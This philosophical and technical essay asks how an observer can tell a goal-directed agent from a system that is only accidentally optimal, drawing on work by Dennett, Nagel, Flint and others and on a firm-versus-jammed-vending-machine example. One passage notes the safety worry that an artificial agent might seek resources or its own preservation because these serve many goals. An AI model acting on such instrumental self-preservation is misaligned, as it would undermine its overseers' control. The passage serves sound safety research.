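# How to Tell an Agent from a System That Only Happens to Behave Optimally

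## Why optimal behaviour is not enough to show agency

An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. People are the standard case, but biologists, economists and computer scientists also apply the word to animals, firms and some computer programs. Goals are hard to see from outside, so when a system keeps doing whatever best serves some outcome, observers usually conclude that it aims at that outcome. This inference is often right, but it fails for systems that behave optimally for an outcome without having any goal.

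*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If the desired outcome is for as little water as possible to come through, no object could do better, including a valve that a plumber chose for the job. The paper describes the rock as accidentally optimal. Weathering gave the rock its width, regardless of the width of the pipe. If rock and pipe were both 10 centimetres across and someone replaced the pipe with one of 12 centimetres, the rock would stay the same size and leave about 30 per cent of the opening clear. The plumber would have bought a larger valve for the wider pipe.

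Kenton and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons", meaning that an agent acts as it does because it expects the action to bring about an outcome it wants. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because watering makes the grass green. If the grass did not need water, he would probably leave the sprinkler off. This "because" is a causal claim, and we can make it without a theory of consciousness. Mr Jones has his habit partly because of what water does to grass, but the rock's effect on the water did not help cause the rock's width.

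### The basic terms

The *system* is whatever the observer has chosen to study, and the *environment* is everything outside it that affects it or that it affects. The environment supplies inputs and the system returns outputs. The *input-output mapping* is the rule that, in the present environment, gives the system's output for each input. The rule may depend on the whole history of past inputs and outputs, and it may give probabilities instead of a single output. The rock's mapping is about as simple as possible, since its output is a 10-centimetre obstruction for every input.

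*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses the word *device* for a system that an observer describes directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, without mentioning a goal. An observer who considers the same system as a possible agent calls the inputs observations, the outputs actions and the mapping a *policy*. A *utility function* is a numerical ranking of outcomes that the system may be pursuing; for the blocked pipe, it would give a higher number to a smaller flow. A policy is optimal for a utility function in a given environment when no other policy achieves a higher expected score there. Optimality therefore depends only on the policy, the utility function and the environment, so a policy can be optimal whatever its origin.

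Formal models of artificial intelligence often use "agent" in a weaker sense. In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent is a system that interacts with an environment in cycles, with a policy that determines each action from the history so far. A parking meter would qualify, because the definition doesn't require the system to pursue a goal.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside to see what else changes. Swapping the pipe is an intervention on the rock's environment. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before a system settles its policy, which it can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it can't.

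### A firm and a stuck vending machine

Besides the rock, Kenton and colleagues mention a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, and that would probably set a different one if it learned that customers' sensitivity to price had changed. Some invented figures make the comparison exact. Each unit costs the firm 2, and at a price of p customers buy 100 − 10p units. Its profit is

(p − 2)(100 − 10p) = −10p² + 120p − 200,

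which is highest at p = 6. At that price the firm sells 40 units, makes 4 on each, and earns 160.

A vending machine in another town sells the same product at the same unit cost and faces identical demand. Its price dial jammed years ago, by chance at 6. The machine also earns 160, and no other price would earn more. On any ordinary day it has the same mapping as the firm, since both charge 6 when a customer arrives.

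Then customers in both towns become twice as sensitive to price, so demand becomes 100 − 20p. Profit is now (p − 2)(100 − 20p), which peaks at a price of 3.5. Once the firm learns of the change, it moves to 3.5, sells 30 units at a margin of 1.5, and earns 45. The machine stays at 6 and sells nothing, because nobody buys at 5 or above any more.

Other changes in demand would have been less revealing:

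| Demand at price p | Best price | Firm's profit | Stuck machine's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − 10p (original) | 6 | 160 | 160 |
| 200 − 20p (twice as many customers) | 6 | 320 | 320 |
| 100 − 8p (slightly less sensitive) | 7.25 | 220.5 | 208 |
| 100 − 20p (twice as sensitive) | 3.5 | 45 | 0 |

When the number of customers doubles, the best price stays at 6, so the firm has no reason to change its price and an observer learns nothing from seeing both prices stay the same. When customers become slightly less sensitive, the profits differ by only about 6 per cent. An observer who looked only at profits might miss that difference, but it is clear from the prices, which are 7.25 and 6. A useful intervention therefore has to change the best output, and an observer should watch the policy rather than rely on the payoff.

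The timing of the intervention also matters. If demand shifts at noon, after the firm has posted its price for the day, the firm also sells nothing that afternoon. It would look like the machine because the intervention came after its policy was set.

### Three kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence about a system is the record of a single run, such as a month of sales at 6. Orseau and colleagues use such a record, one observed sequence of inputs and outputs, to calculate the probability that it came from an agent rather than a device. But a run covers only the situations that came up, and luck can affect it. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025), Kagan, Earp and colleagues point out that the best player at a poker table can still lose to bad cards, so a poor result is weak evidence against agency. A good result can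 mislead in the same way, especially when the observer noticed the system only because it had succeeded.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made this point about business. He borrowed a model from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs on average would still be playing, and in each of them one player would have stayed ahead the whole time by chance alone. Alchian concluded that luck could still explain why a firm has survived for a century. To judge whether it does, one would first need to know how many firms started and how large and frequent their risks were.

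Much of this problem goes away when the observer knows the system's whole mapping from inputs to outputs in the present environment, including its responses to rare inputs. A system that gives the best response to each of a thousand different inputs is harder to attribute to chance than a system with one output. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores whole policies by how well a supposed goal predicts them. In the paper's experiments, an optimal policy generally scored lower when the goal was easy to reach. The more policies do well by some standard, the less an observer can infer from one policy's success about what produced it.

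The firm and the machine have the same mapping in the original market, so even complete knowledge of it would not tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem with the method of Orseau and colleagues, arguing that it may classify the rock as an agent because it considers only what a system actually does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has a related limit, since a score taken under one set of conditions may not apply under others. They suggest that interventions might separate a system's true goals from spurious ones that only fit its behaviour so far.

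The firm and the machine differ in how their mappings change when the environment works differently. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in another way, and they turn this definition into a formal test. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) start from the same idea in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. Their "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adjust when that relation changes, so that it maintains or improves its performance. They note that this excludes objects that succeed entirely by accident. The firm's change of price cannot directly show that it meets the requirement of an internal representation, because the price is only an output.

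This kind of evidence can also mislead, as Alchian's paper shows. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol moves to a different road, the traffic moves with it, although no traveller has changed route. Someone who watched only the traffic would see what looks like adaptation. The same would happen with a few hundred vending machines whose dials had jammed at random prices. If customers became more sensitive to price, the machines stuck at 6 would close, those near 3.5 would do best, and the typical price among survivors would fall towards the new optimum, although every dial was still jammed. Alchian describes this as the environment *adopting* the survivors rather than the survivors adapting to it. To find out whether a particular system adapts,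 an observer has to follow that system through the change.

One well-timed change of policy can also be a coincidence. A worn dial might slip from 6 to 3.5 in the same week that demand shifts. The observer can test for this by changing demand several more times, in different directions and at times they choose, because a worn dial is unlikely to land on the best price every time.

### Responding to an input and changing the rule of response

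Responding to its surroundings is not enough to make a system an agent, because it can respond optimally without ever changing its rule. Suppose that demand in the original market rises to 120 − 10p on hot days, which makes the best price 7. A second vending machine has a thermometer, and a chance fault in its wiring makes it charge 6 on ordinary days and 7 on hot ones. It does what a profit-maximising firm would do in both kinds of weather. Now customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that demand is 100 − 20p on ordinary days and 120 − 20p on hot ones. The best prices fall to 3.5 on ordinary days and 4 on hot ones. The firm changes its rule to charge these prices, but the machine goes on switching between 6 and 7 and sells nothing in any weather.

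Kagan and colleagues divide systems along similar lines. Systems in their simplest class map inputs directly to outputs and have no memory. Those in the next class have internal states, so past inputs affect the response, but they combine past and present in a fixed way. In the highest class, the system's earlier activity changes the transformation rules themselves. Kagan and colleagues treat membership in this class as necessary but not sufficient for agency, which seems right because a rule can change without improving, as the worn dial shows. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly describes a system as autonomous if it runs a fixed control law without outside help, and as having agency once it can alter the elements of that law while it operates.

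The distinction is less sharp than these definitions suggest. The firm learns about the new demand from somewhere, perhaps from its sales figures, and those figures are inputs too. An observer could write down one very large, unchanging mapping from every possible sales history to a price. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a policy counts as adaptive or fixed depends on which changes of output the observer treats as adaptation. A test with altered environments is therefore still an input-output test, though a richer one, and a long enough stored list of responses could in principle pass it. The firm and the machine still differ in practice. When demand changes and the same news is available to both, only the firm adjusts its price to suit.

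### What the difference predicts

The distinction matters for predicting what a system will do in untried conditions. A system that acts for the sake of an outcome will probably keep pursuing it when circumstances change, and may do so with outputs it has never produced before. A system that succeeds by accident gives no such assurance. If a government taxes the product at 2 per unit in the original market, the firm's unit cost rises to 4 and its best price to 7, so an official who knows that the firm seeks profit can predict that buyers will pay half the tax. The stuck machine will still charge 6. Its sales records before the tax would have looked just like the firm's, so an official who inferred a profit motive from them would have predicted the wrong price.

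Kenton and colleagues are concerned about safety. An artificial agent that pursues its goal competently may do harm in situations its designers did not foresee, and it may seek resources or its own preservation because these help with many goals. A system that behaved well in testing only by accident can also fail in a new setting, but like the rock in the wider pipe, it would not try to bring about the outcome by other means.

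## Reaching the same end by different routes

The oldest behavioural test for a goal is to put an obstacle between a system and some outcome, or start the system from somewhere else, and see whether it still gets there. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), illustrated the idea with Romeo and some iron filings. Filings near a magnet move straight towards it, and Romeo moves just as directly towards Juliet when nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way round. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path, which may or may not end at the magnet depending on accidents, while Romeo has a fixed end and "the path may be modified indefinitely".

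Without an obstacle, Romeo and the filings behave alike, just as the firm and the stuck vending machine charged the same price in the original market. The wall makes them behave differently. An observer can see this difference without asking Romeo what he wants, and so can try the same test on a beetle or a machine.

### Purpose as negative feedback

By the 1940s engineers had built machines that could pass tests of this kind. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that machines and living organisms could be purposeful in the same sense. They proposed studying any object through its outputs and how these relate to its inputs, leaving aside its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with something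 else.

They admitted that this was vague and gave examples. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. People usually fire guns at targets but can also fire them at random, so hitting something is not part of how a gun works. A torpedo that seeks its target is itself purposeful, because signals from the target control its course.

The torpedo steers by negative feedback, which means that each correction is in the opposite direction to the error. Suppose it is 8 degrees off course and corrects half of the remaining error every second. The error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If a current pushes the torpedo back to 6 degrees off course, the error falls again, to 3 and then 1.5. If the feedback is too strong, the error grows instead. A torpedo that corrected two and a half times the error would go from 8 degrees to the right to 12 to the left,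 then 18 to the right and 27 to the left. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that misses its target because its swings grow in this way. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

Some purposeful behaviour is too quick to correct midway. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that it cannot adjust its movement to anything it sees after it starts. If the frog jumped aside mid-strike, the snake would miss, but this would not show that the snake had never aimed at the frog. The same is true of the firm that had already posted its price for the day.

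The philosopher Richard Taylor published two critical replies in 1950. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), complained that he seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper, including its definition of behaviour and its use of the word "correlation". Two of his points have lasted. A pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind swings back to its lowest point, although it has no purpose. People also look for things that do not exist, and a nonexistent object cannot send signals to guide the search.

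Rosenblueth and Wiener held that only observable behaviour should count, and they accepted some odd cases of purpose, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. Their position is consistent, but a compass needle is magnetised iron that turns towards north, much as James's filings move towards the magnet. If the needle has a purpose, we can no longer use the test to make James's distinction.

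### Persistence and plasticity

Other philosophers and biologists tried to say more exactly what Romeo does that the filings do not. The main attempts were Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), Richard Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) and Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). This tradition relied on two properties, which Tugby (2024) summarises in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if, within some range, it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome.

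Sommerhoff wanted one account to cover people, organisms that cannot form intentions, and machines. He defined adaptation partly by what would have happened in other circumstances. For Braithwaite, the starting points for reaching the same end included different environmental conditions as well as different positions.

Nagel made the idea more formal. He described a system's condition at any moment by the values of its parts, and picked out some state G as the possible goal. The system is "directively organised" with respect to G if, when a change in one part would by itself take the system out of G, the other parts change in ways that keep it in G or move it back towards G. Nagel's example was human blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. When the proportion rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. The degree of organisation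 depends on how wide a range of changes the system can absorb.

None of this mentions a mind, and an observer can check it by experiment. Nagel saw that as a reason to prefer his account to that of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved programme controls it. Nagel argued that nobody can see such a programme, yet people judge reliably which processes have goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, answers that this confuses how we recognise a goal with what it is to have one. The distinction helps the behavioural test, because persistence could be good evidence of a goal even if having a goal means something else, provided that systems without goals rarely persist.

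### The ball in the bowl

Systems without goals often reach the same end by different routes too. For example, a ball in a smooth bowl of thick oil might move so slowly that its distance from the bottom halves every second. Released 8 centimetres to the left, it is 4 centimetres away after one second, then 2, then 1, and within a millimetre after seven seconds. It also reaches the bottom from 3 centimetres to the right. If someone flicks it back up to 6 centimetres on the way down, it returns through 3 and 1.5. The ball is plastic and persistent with respect to the bottom of the bowl, and its distances form exactly the same series as the torpedo's errors, so an observer with only the numbers could not tell which came from the torpedo.

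Nagel knew of this problem and adopted a further condition from Sommerhoff to deal with it. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, or "orthogonal", so that within limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others at the same moment. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. With the ball, by contrast, the laws of motion seem to make the force pulling it back depend on how far it has moved.

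Whether this excludes the ball depends on which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Mark Bedau examined the possibilities and found that each one either included systems without goals or excluded systems with them.

| What the condition requires | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes its length |
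| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
| The restoring forces are independent but also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most systems with goals fail, because they keep these forces in balance |
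| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | The ball in the bowl qualifies after all |

The last row is the version that Nagel adopted in answer to criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. Bedau points out that someone can take a bowl apart as well as a governor. If the bowl shatters, nothing brings the ball back. In a shallow bowl, the sideways force on the ball is roughly its weight multiplied by the slope beneath it. The laws of nature fix that relation but not the slope, which depends on the bowl's shape. On a flat tray, no sideways force acts on a ball 8 centimetres from the centre. The ball's return therefore depends on how the system is put together, just as the governor's control of the engine does, so a condition loose enough to readmit the governor also readmits the ball.

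Making the mechanism more complicated does not make a system goal-directed either. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from a second pendulum, with a rubber string whose length varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This complicates the link between a disturbance and the pendulum's return, but the pendulum has no more of a goal than before.

The 1943 paper contains another possible safeguard. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved purpose for "active" behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for its output. A ball rolling downhill would not qualify, because its energy comes from whoever lifted it. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy comes from the air. By that standard, a hawk soaring in search of prey is not behaving purposefully, which seems wrong.

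Bedau suggests that the ball lacks a goal at least partly because its return to the bottom does no good to anything. He imagines a creature whose organ of balance resembles a marble in a bowl. The marble moves just as the ball did, but its movements now help the creature and belong to a goal-directed system. Benefit cannot be enough, though, since a rock that happens to block a leaking pipe may do a household as much good as a valve. An observer also cannot discover whether the marble's movements benefit anything by pushing it around.

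Someone could instead accept that the ball has a goal to a very slight degree. Nagel rejected this because the label would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and distinguish nothing. Okasha questions the whole debate's assumption that people already know which systems have goals and can check a definition against that knowledge. But even if we call the ball slightly goal-directed, the matching series of numbers does not show whether the ball would behave like the torpedo in new conditions.

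### Absent mice and bowls of cream

The test wrongly includes the ball, which has no goal, and it also excludes some systems that do have goals. Israel Scheffler made this second objection in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) and in a later book. His best-known example, from the book, is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole when there is no mouse. The cat still seems to be hunting, although it has no route to a mouse, let alone several, and cannot correct its course using signals from one.

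A natural repair is to say that if a mouse came out, the cat would chase it, running round the furniture if necessary. Tugby thinks this is probably the best option for a theory like Nagel's, but he shows how hard it is to state without exceptions. If the owner would offer the cat salmon the moment a mouse appeared, the cat would take the salmon and not catch the mouse, although it had been hunting mice until then. Adding the condition "unless something prevented it" makes the statement true of almost anything.

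These exceptions are more serious for a definition than for an experiment, because an observer can repeat the trial without the salmon. But repetition does not always help. Tugby cites the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that aims to kill but systematically misses, so it usually only wounds. An observer who ran more trials would collect more evidence for the mistaken conclusion that the bird aims to wound.

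Scheffler's other objection is that one piece of behaviour can fit several goals. The cat would go after a mouse if one appeared, but it would also go after a bowl of cream, and that does not show that it is crouching there to get cream. Successful behaviour can also fit more than one goal. A torpedo that homes in on sound and always reaches the ship also always reaches the loudest noise nearby. Towing a noisy buoy behind the ship would separate these two goals, but an observer has to think of the alternative before designing the trial.

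A better experiment would be to let the cat see that the hole is empty. If it then walks away, it was probably waiting for a mouse, since an empty hole has no bearing on cream. The point at which a system gives up can therefore help show what its goal was. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, keep the idea of compensating for disturbances but also require an action to begin and end in ways that make sense given its goal, and they count coherent abandonment as one such ending. James's filings, by contrast, would press against the card for as long as the magnet was there.

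### Optimising systems and bottle caps

AI researchers have returned to these questions because they want to know which systems push the world towards particular outcomes. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere within a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders, together with the materials for a house, is one such system. If someone removed a wall overnight, the builders would put it back the next day. The definition applies to the whole physical system and does not require a separate part that does the optimising.

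One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of 2 by starting from a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later steps correct for the change and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. A guess of −3 leads the program to −1.414. With the step size he gives, a guess of 100 is followed by one of about −3,900, and the guesses keep growing in magnitude. Flint says every basin has an edge, and disturbances that stay well inside this one will not show where its edge is.

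Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, though a weak one. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball on its own, but a capable robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Flint treats the difference as one of degree, because the robot makes the system robust to more kinds of disturbance. This preserves James's contrast in a weaker form, with the filings and Romeo at different points on one scale.

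He also describes a property he calls *retargetability*, which separates the two cases more sharply. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target but leave it just as good at reaching one. Reversing a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest. No change that small would make the ball alone roll somewhere else. Retargetability suggests that something in the system represents the target separately from the means of reaching it. Even a simple system can be retargetable, since a small turn of the dial gives a thermostat a new target. An observer may have to open the robot to find what to change, and then the evidence no longer comes from behaviour alone.

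Flint was responding partly to Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which criticises a different definition, on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap keeps far more water in a bottle than would stay there without it, but Filan argues that the cap is only a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay in. He also gives the example of his liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and hardly anything else it could do would make him much richer, but it is not optimising his bank balance.

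The definition also excludes some systems that are optimizing, as Filan notes in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. A plumber might hold a leak closed while a colleague stands ready to take over if she stops. The leak would stay closed without her, yet she is certainly trying to stop it.

Flint's definition correctly excludes the bottle cap. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the system does not move from a larger set of configurations to a smaller one, and a molecule placed outside will not come back. The rock from the previous section fails for the same reason if it stays where it lands after being knocked out of the pipe. But suppose the rock is round and the pipe narrows downstream. Wherever someone drops the rock upstream, the current carries it to the narrow part, where it blocks the flow. If someone pushes it back, the water returns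 it. This is an optimising system on Flint's definition, although the rock's width still has nothing to do with the pipe.

Filan instead concludes from his examples that a good definition should refer to the procedure inside a system. Someone could then recognise an optimiser without running it, which matters if running it might be dangerous. He did not have such a definition, and in a later review of his post he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, also reports that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

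### Disturbing the state while the workings stay the same

A push, a new starting position and an overwritten guess all change the state of the world at one moment. They don't change how the world works, including what each action does. An observer who starts the torpedo from a hundred different headings learns much more of its input-output mapping than from a single run. But a system without a goal may have the same mapping, just as the stuck vending machine had the same mapping as the firm.

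Suppose someone crosses the torpedo's steering wires, so that a command to turn left now turns it right. If its rule is fixed, it still gives commands that would have halved the error, but each one now increases the error by half. An error of 8 degrees grows to 12, then 18, then 27. A human pilot who had steered by the same rule would reverse the commands after learning about the wires, and bring the error down to 4, 2 and 1 as before. No starting position or push would have distinguished the pilot from the torpedo while the wires were connected correctly, because both gave the same command for every error.

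In a review published with Flint's essay, the reviewer makes the related objection that an agent can steer a class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in, and that this takes learning as well as optimisation. The round rock cannot do this, because in a wider pipe the current that used to return it to its place would wash it away.

James's wall is harder to classify. It changes what happens when Romeo walks straight ahead, so it seems to alter how his world works as well as its state. But a toy robot could get round the same wall with a fixed rule, such as heading for a light and, after any collision, following the obstacle until the way is clear. Seeing a system get past an obstacle therefore does not show that it worked out a new route, unless the observer has some reason to think it had no rule for such obstacles beforehand.

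## The intentional stance, and why some goal fits every behaviour

Obstacle tests use a system's movements as evidence of a goal. Daniel Dennett instead considered how well observers can predict the system. He argued that if treating it as an agent reliably predicts what it does, then it really has beliefs and desires, and that having them means nothing more than being predictable in this way.

### Three ways to predict a system

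In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer taking the *design stance* ignores the material and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what the clock would do when full of liquid helium.

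An observer who takes the *intentional stance* assumes that the system is rational. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. In chess, this seldom predicts a single move, but it may narrow the legal moves to about half a dozen.

The official who expected the profit-seeking firm to raise its price to 7 after the tax was using the intentional stance. The physical stance works better for the stuck vending machine, since anyone who knows the dial is jammed predicts its behaviour correctly every time.

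Dennett counts a system as having beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". He applies the stance to people and other mammals, to chess computers and, in a very thin sense, to clams and thermostats. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that choice doesn't affect whether its predictions come true. To show this, Dennett imagines Martian physicists who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors, without mentioning beliefs. They would miss a real pattern if they did not see that the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements and the market would have responded in the same way.

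Many people find it hard to accept that thermostats belong on the list. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests attributing thoughts and wants to a system only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. This would allow us to attribute a want to a broker whose phone call, email and nod across the trading floor all serve it, but not to a simple thermostat, because one mechanical description already covers every occasion on which it switches off the boiler.

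### Reasons as causes

The standard theory of action requires more than predictability. Donald Davidson set it out in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), arguing that a person's reason for acting is a desire and a belief that cause the action. Suppose a woman turns on a light. She wants to read, but she would also like a friend across the street to know she is home, and she knows the friend will see the light. Either reason would make sense of her action, but if only the wish to read moved her, she did not do it for the friend to see. Davidson held that the difference lies in which reason caused her to act.

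Davidson later saw that the cause also has to work in the right way. He imagined a climber who wants to be free of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he does not let go intentionally. Later philosophers have tried to say which kinds of causation make a movement intentional, and some require the mental states to keep guiding the movement while it happens.

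On this theory the rock and the stuck machine are not agents, because they have no mental states to cause what they do. This is the right verdict, but an observer who sees only behaviour can't directly check whether a system has mental states. Dennett instead says that once the intentional stance succeeds in predicting an object's behaviour, we try to interpret the object's internal states as representations. They count as representations because of their role in regulating its behaviour. He thinks the human brain probably contains something like a language, since a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited variety of situations, but he treats this as a further hypothesis that successful prediction does not prove.

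Dennett treats beliefs as causes. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he gives the example of a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. What people take the sign to mean predicts the crowd better than its typography does, and he holds that anyone who finds such a regularity has found a cause. He and the stricter realists disagree about whether each belief must also be a separate item in the head. Kenton and colleagues' causal test does not settle this, because it does not examine what inside the system makes the policy adapt.

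### A goal for the lectern

Dennett himself raised the most serious problem for his view. He said that we could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict, correctly, that the lectern will not move.

The same trick works for any system. Its policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 to a history if every output in it is the one the policy would produce, and 0 otherwise. For the stuck vending machine, the function is 1 if the price is always 6 and 0 otherwise. When customers become twice as sensitive to price, the machine sells nothing but still scores 1, while the firm scores 0 because it changes its price to 3.5. Changing demand can't expose the trick, because the utility function depends only on the machine's outputs and the best output stays the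 same whatever its effect on the world.

An observer could rule out goals of this kind by requiring that a goal concern something outside the system, such as profit. But the observer could still make such a goal fit any behaviour by attributing the right beliefs to the system. For example, the machine's prices are also perfectly consistent with wanting profit, as the firm does, but believing that customers will boycott it for ever if it charges anything except 6.

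Computer scientists met a related problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, the task of working out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. In the basic version, the investigator knows the policy and how the environment works, and looks for a reward function R that gives a number to each state of the world. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000), worked out which reward functions fit. Let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and let Pₐ hold the same probabilities for some other action a. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The total reward to expect from each starting state is then

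V = (I − γP)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P − Pₐ)V ≥ 0

for every state and every alternative action. In words, the policy's own choice must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other choice leads to.

If R is zero everywhere, V is zero too, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is therefore optimal for the zero reward, as it is for any reward that is the same in all states. To get a more informative answer, Ng and Russell added sensible preferences that did not come from the observed behaviour. They favoured rewards under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and small rewards over large ones.

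The zero reward is useless because it fits every system, so it can't be used to predict what any of them will do. The tailor-made utility function predicts every output, but only because the observer has copied the policy into it, so it is useless too.

### A mathematical version of the stance

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) sets out a mathematical framework for proving results of this kind. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

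They describe the system as a *transducer*, which writes out its input-output mapping one step at a time. A transducer gives the probabilities for the next output and, after that output and an input have occurred, turns into a new transducer that describes the behaviour from then on. For example, the vending machine with the thermometer turns into one that will charge 7 next when its input is "hot". Outputs can depend on earlier inputs but not on later ones, and the observer knows the whole policy.

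The environment is also a transducer, with the inputs and outputs reversed. It takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal that marks either success or nothing. The system never receives this signal. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once, and a policy is optimal if no other policy is more likely to do so. McGregor and colleagues call an environment with such a signal a *teleo-environment*.

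If a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, the observer may treat the system as if it believed the world worked like that environment and wanted the success signal to occur. McGregor and colleagues call this a permissible attribution. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, since beliefs can be false, and the same system may have many permissible attributions.

In this framework every system has at least one permissible attribution. In the environment that McGregor and colleagues call "doom", success has zero probability under every policy, so all policies tie for best. Like the zero reward, doom makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits a machine that sets its prices by tossing a coin as well as it fits the firm.

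A stricter condition is that a system's policy be the *only* optimal one in some environment. McGregor and colleagues prove that the policies that can meet this condition are exactly the deterministic ones, which never leave an output to chance. For any such policy, they construct a testing environment that returns random sensor readings and gives a 3/4 chance of success at every step. As soon as an action departs from the policy, the environment changes to doom.

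For the stuck machine, the testing environment requires a price of 6 at every step. The chance of having had no success is 1/4 after one step, 1/16 after two and 1/64 after three, so the machine is certain to succeed eventually. A rival that charges 6 at the first step and 7 at the second has only two chances before success becomes impossible, so it fails with probability 1/16. Every other policy also has some probability of failing, so the machine's policy is the only optimal one.

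A random policy can't be uniquely optimal in this way because its success probability is an average of the success probabilities of the policies it chooses between. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives 0.7, which is worse than the first policy alone. If the two policies were equally good, choosing by coin toss would be no better than using either one.

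This argument can fail when the system's memory is limited. The second paper adapts a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but can never remember whether he has already passed one. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p). The unique optimal policy without memory is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit (p = 1/2), which gives him a 1/4 chance of leaving at the second.

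McGregor and colleagues describe their main result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Behaviour that is uniquely optimal for some goal is distinguished only by being deterministic, and the behaviour of rocks and jammed dials is deterministic too. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, which try to detect agents from behaviour. The result means that checking whether a suitable goal exists is not enough to identify an agent. A method that ranks goals by plausibility could still work, but its results would depend on the ranking.

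### Beliefs that assume failure

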